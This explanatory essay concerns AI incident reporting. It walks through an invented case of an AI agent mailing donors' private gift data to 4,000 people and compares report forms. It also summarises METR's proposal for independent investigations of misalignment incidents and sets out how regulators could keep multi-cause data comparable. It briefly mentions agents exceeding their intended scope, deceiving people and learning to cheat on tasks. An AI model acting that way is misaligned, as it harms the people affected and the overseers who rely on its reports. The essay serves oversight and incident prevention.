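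In an invented example, a charity employee tells an AI agent to "send out the donor list update", meaning a newsletter for everyone on the list. The agent emails 4,000 donors a spreadsheet of one another's names and gifts. A privacy filter checked the text of the email but not the attachment. A manager had also switched off the approval step for large mailings to save time.

| Field | One-cause form | Multi-factor form |
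|---|---|---|
| Cause, or cognitive error | The AI misunderstood its instructions | It took "donor list" to mean a file and did not check |
| System | No field | The privacy filter ignored attachments |
| Context | No field | The request was ambiguous, and the email tool allowed large mailings without approval |
| Organisation (added from HFACS) | No field | A manager had removed the approval step to save time |
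| How the factors combined | No field | The leak needed the misunderstanding, the gap in the filter and the missing approval |
| Evidence | No field | The agent's log, the filter's settings and an interview with the manager |
| Likely repair | Word requests more carefully | Scan attachments and restore approval for large mailings |

The answer on the one-cause form is true, and clearer requests would help. But the next misunderstanding might involve the payroll file, and the filter would let it through with no approval step to stop it. Without the field for how the factors combined, a reader also could not tell whether the missing approval step was necessary for this leak or just a bad practice the investigator noticed.

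### METR's proposal for deeper investigations

Even a good incident report form depends on someone investigating the incident. METR's *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents* (28 July 2026) proposes that AI companies keep systematic records of incidents in which agents violate people's intentions, and that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

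The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the access independent investigators would need. They would run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. In the most thorough investigations, developers would also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour changed. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR also suggests narrower first inquiries to establish the basic facts.

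METR allows for more than one root cause. It asks what motives drove an agent, how training and deployment produced them, whether the developer's repairs would address the "root causes", and which safeguards were active. But its proposal is mainly about the model's tendencies. An investigator could answer most of METR's questions about the attack on Hugging Face without finding out who approved the restart on 7 July, though the staff interviews might reveal it.

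Retraining without some of the data has the same weakness as correcting only one wrong figure in the invented population table. If two sets of training tasks can each teach an agent to cheat on their own, removing just one may change little. Testing each extra combination requires training another model.

Anthropic has agreed to give METR some of this access. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement lasts eight weeks and the two sides can extend it, whereas METR's researchers spent six days at OpenAI under narrower terms. Both companies agreed voluntarily. Fortune (2026) quotes the policy researcher Peter Wildeford, who compares the situation to a plane crash and says the public would be furious if the manufacturer limited the investigation. In Common Dreams, two experts argue that no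 US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate such incidents, and call for a federal body that can compel companies to provide documents and testimony.

### Comparable data without a single cause

Regulators have good reasons to want standard forms, since a free-form report may explain one incident well but be hard to compare with others. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that shared fields would make data collection more consistent and help researchers track incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) treats the policy goal as one of seven choices in designing a reporting system. A regulator that only wants to count injuries needs much less detail than one that wants to prevent them.

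Incident reports can list several causes and still provide comparable data. If a form lists ten possible factors and the company can tick any number of them, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible answers, compared with ten if it must choose one. A computer can still count them. A regulator could then see, for example, that missing approval steps and excessive permissions often occur together.

The cost is more disagreement. If two reviewers agree on each box 90% of the time, independently, the chance that they agree on all ten is:

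0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

Regulators should therefore compare incidents one factor at a time and not treat each combination of ticked boxes as a category. They should also let companies answer "unknown", because an empty box could mean that a factor was absent or that nobody checked for it.

A regulator can also collect comparable facts about an incident before anyone knows its causes. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores 44 incidents on how far each agent exceeded its intended scope and how much it tried to deceive people. Researchers can compare these scores without settling the causes. First reports could have similar fields for the harm, the agent's actions and the safeguards in use, with any causes marked as provisional until the final report.

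A form with ticked factors should also include a short written explanation, because two incidents can involve the same factors in different ways. To check companies' forms, a regulator could give two investigators the full logs of a few incidents and have each fill in a form without seeing the company's. If the investigators regularly found factors that companies had left out, the regulator would know which factors it was undercounting.
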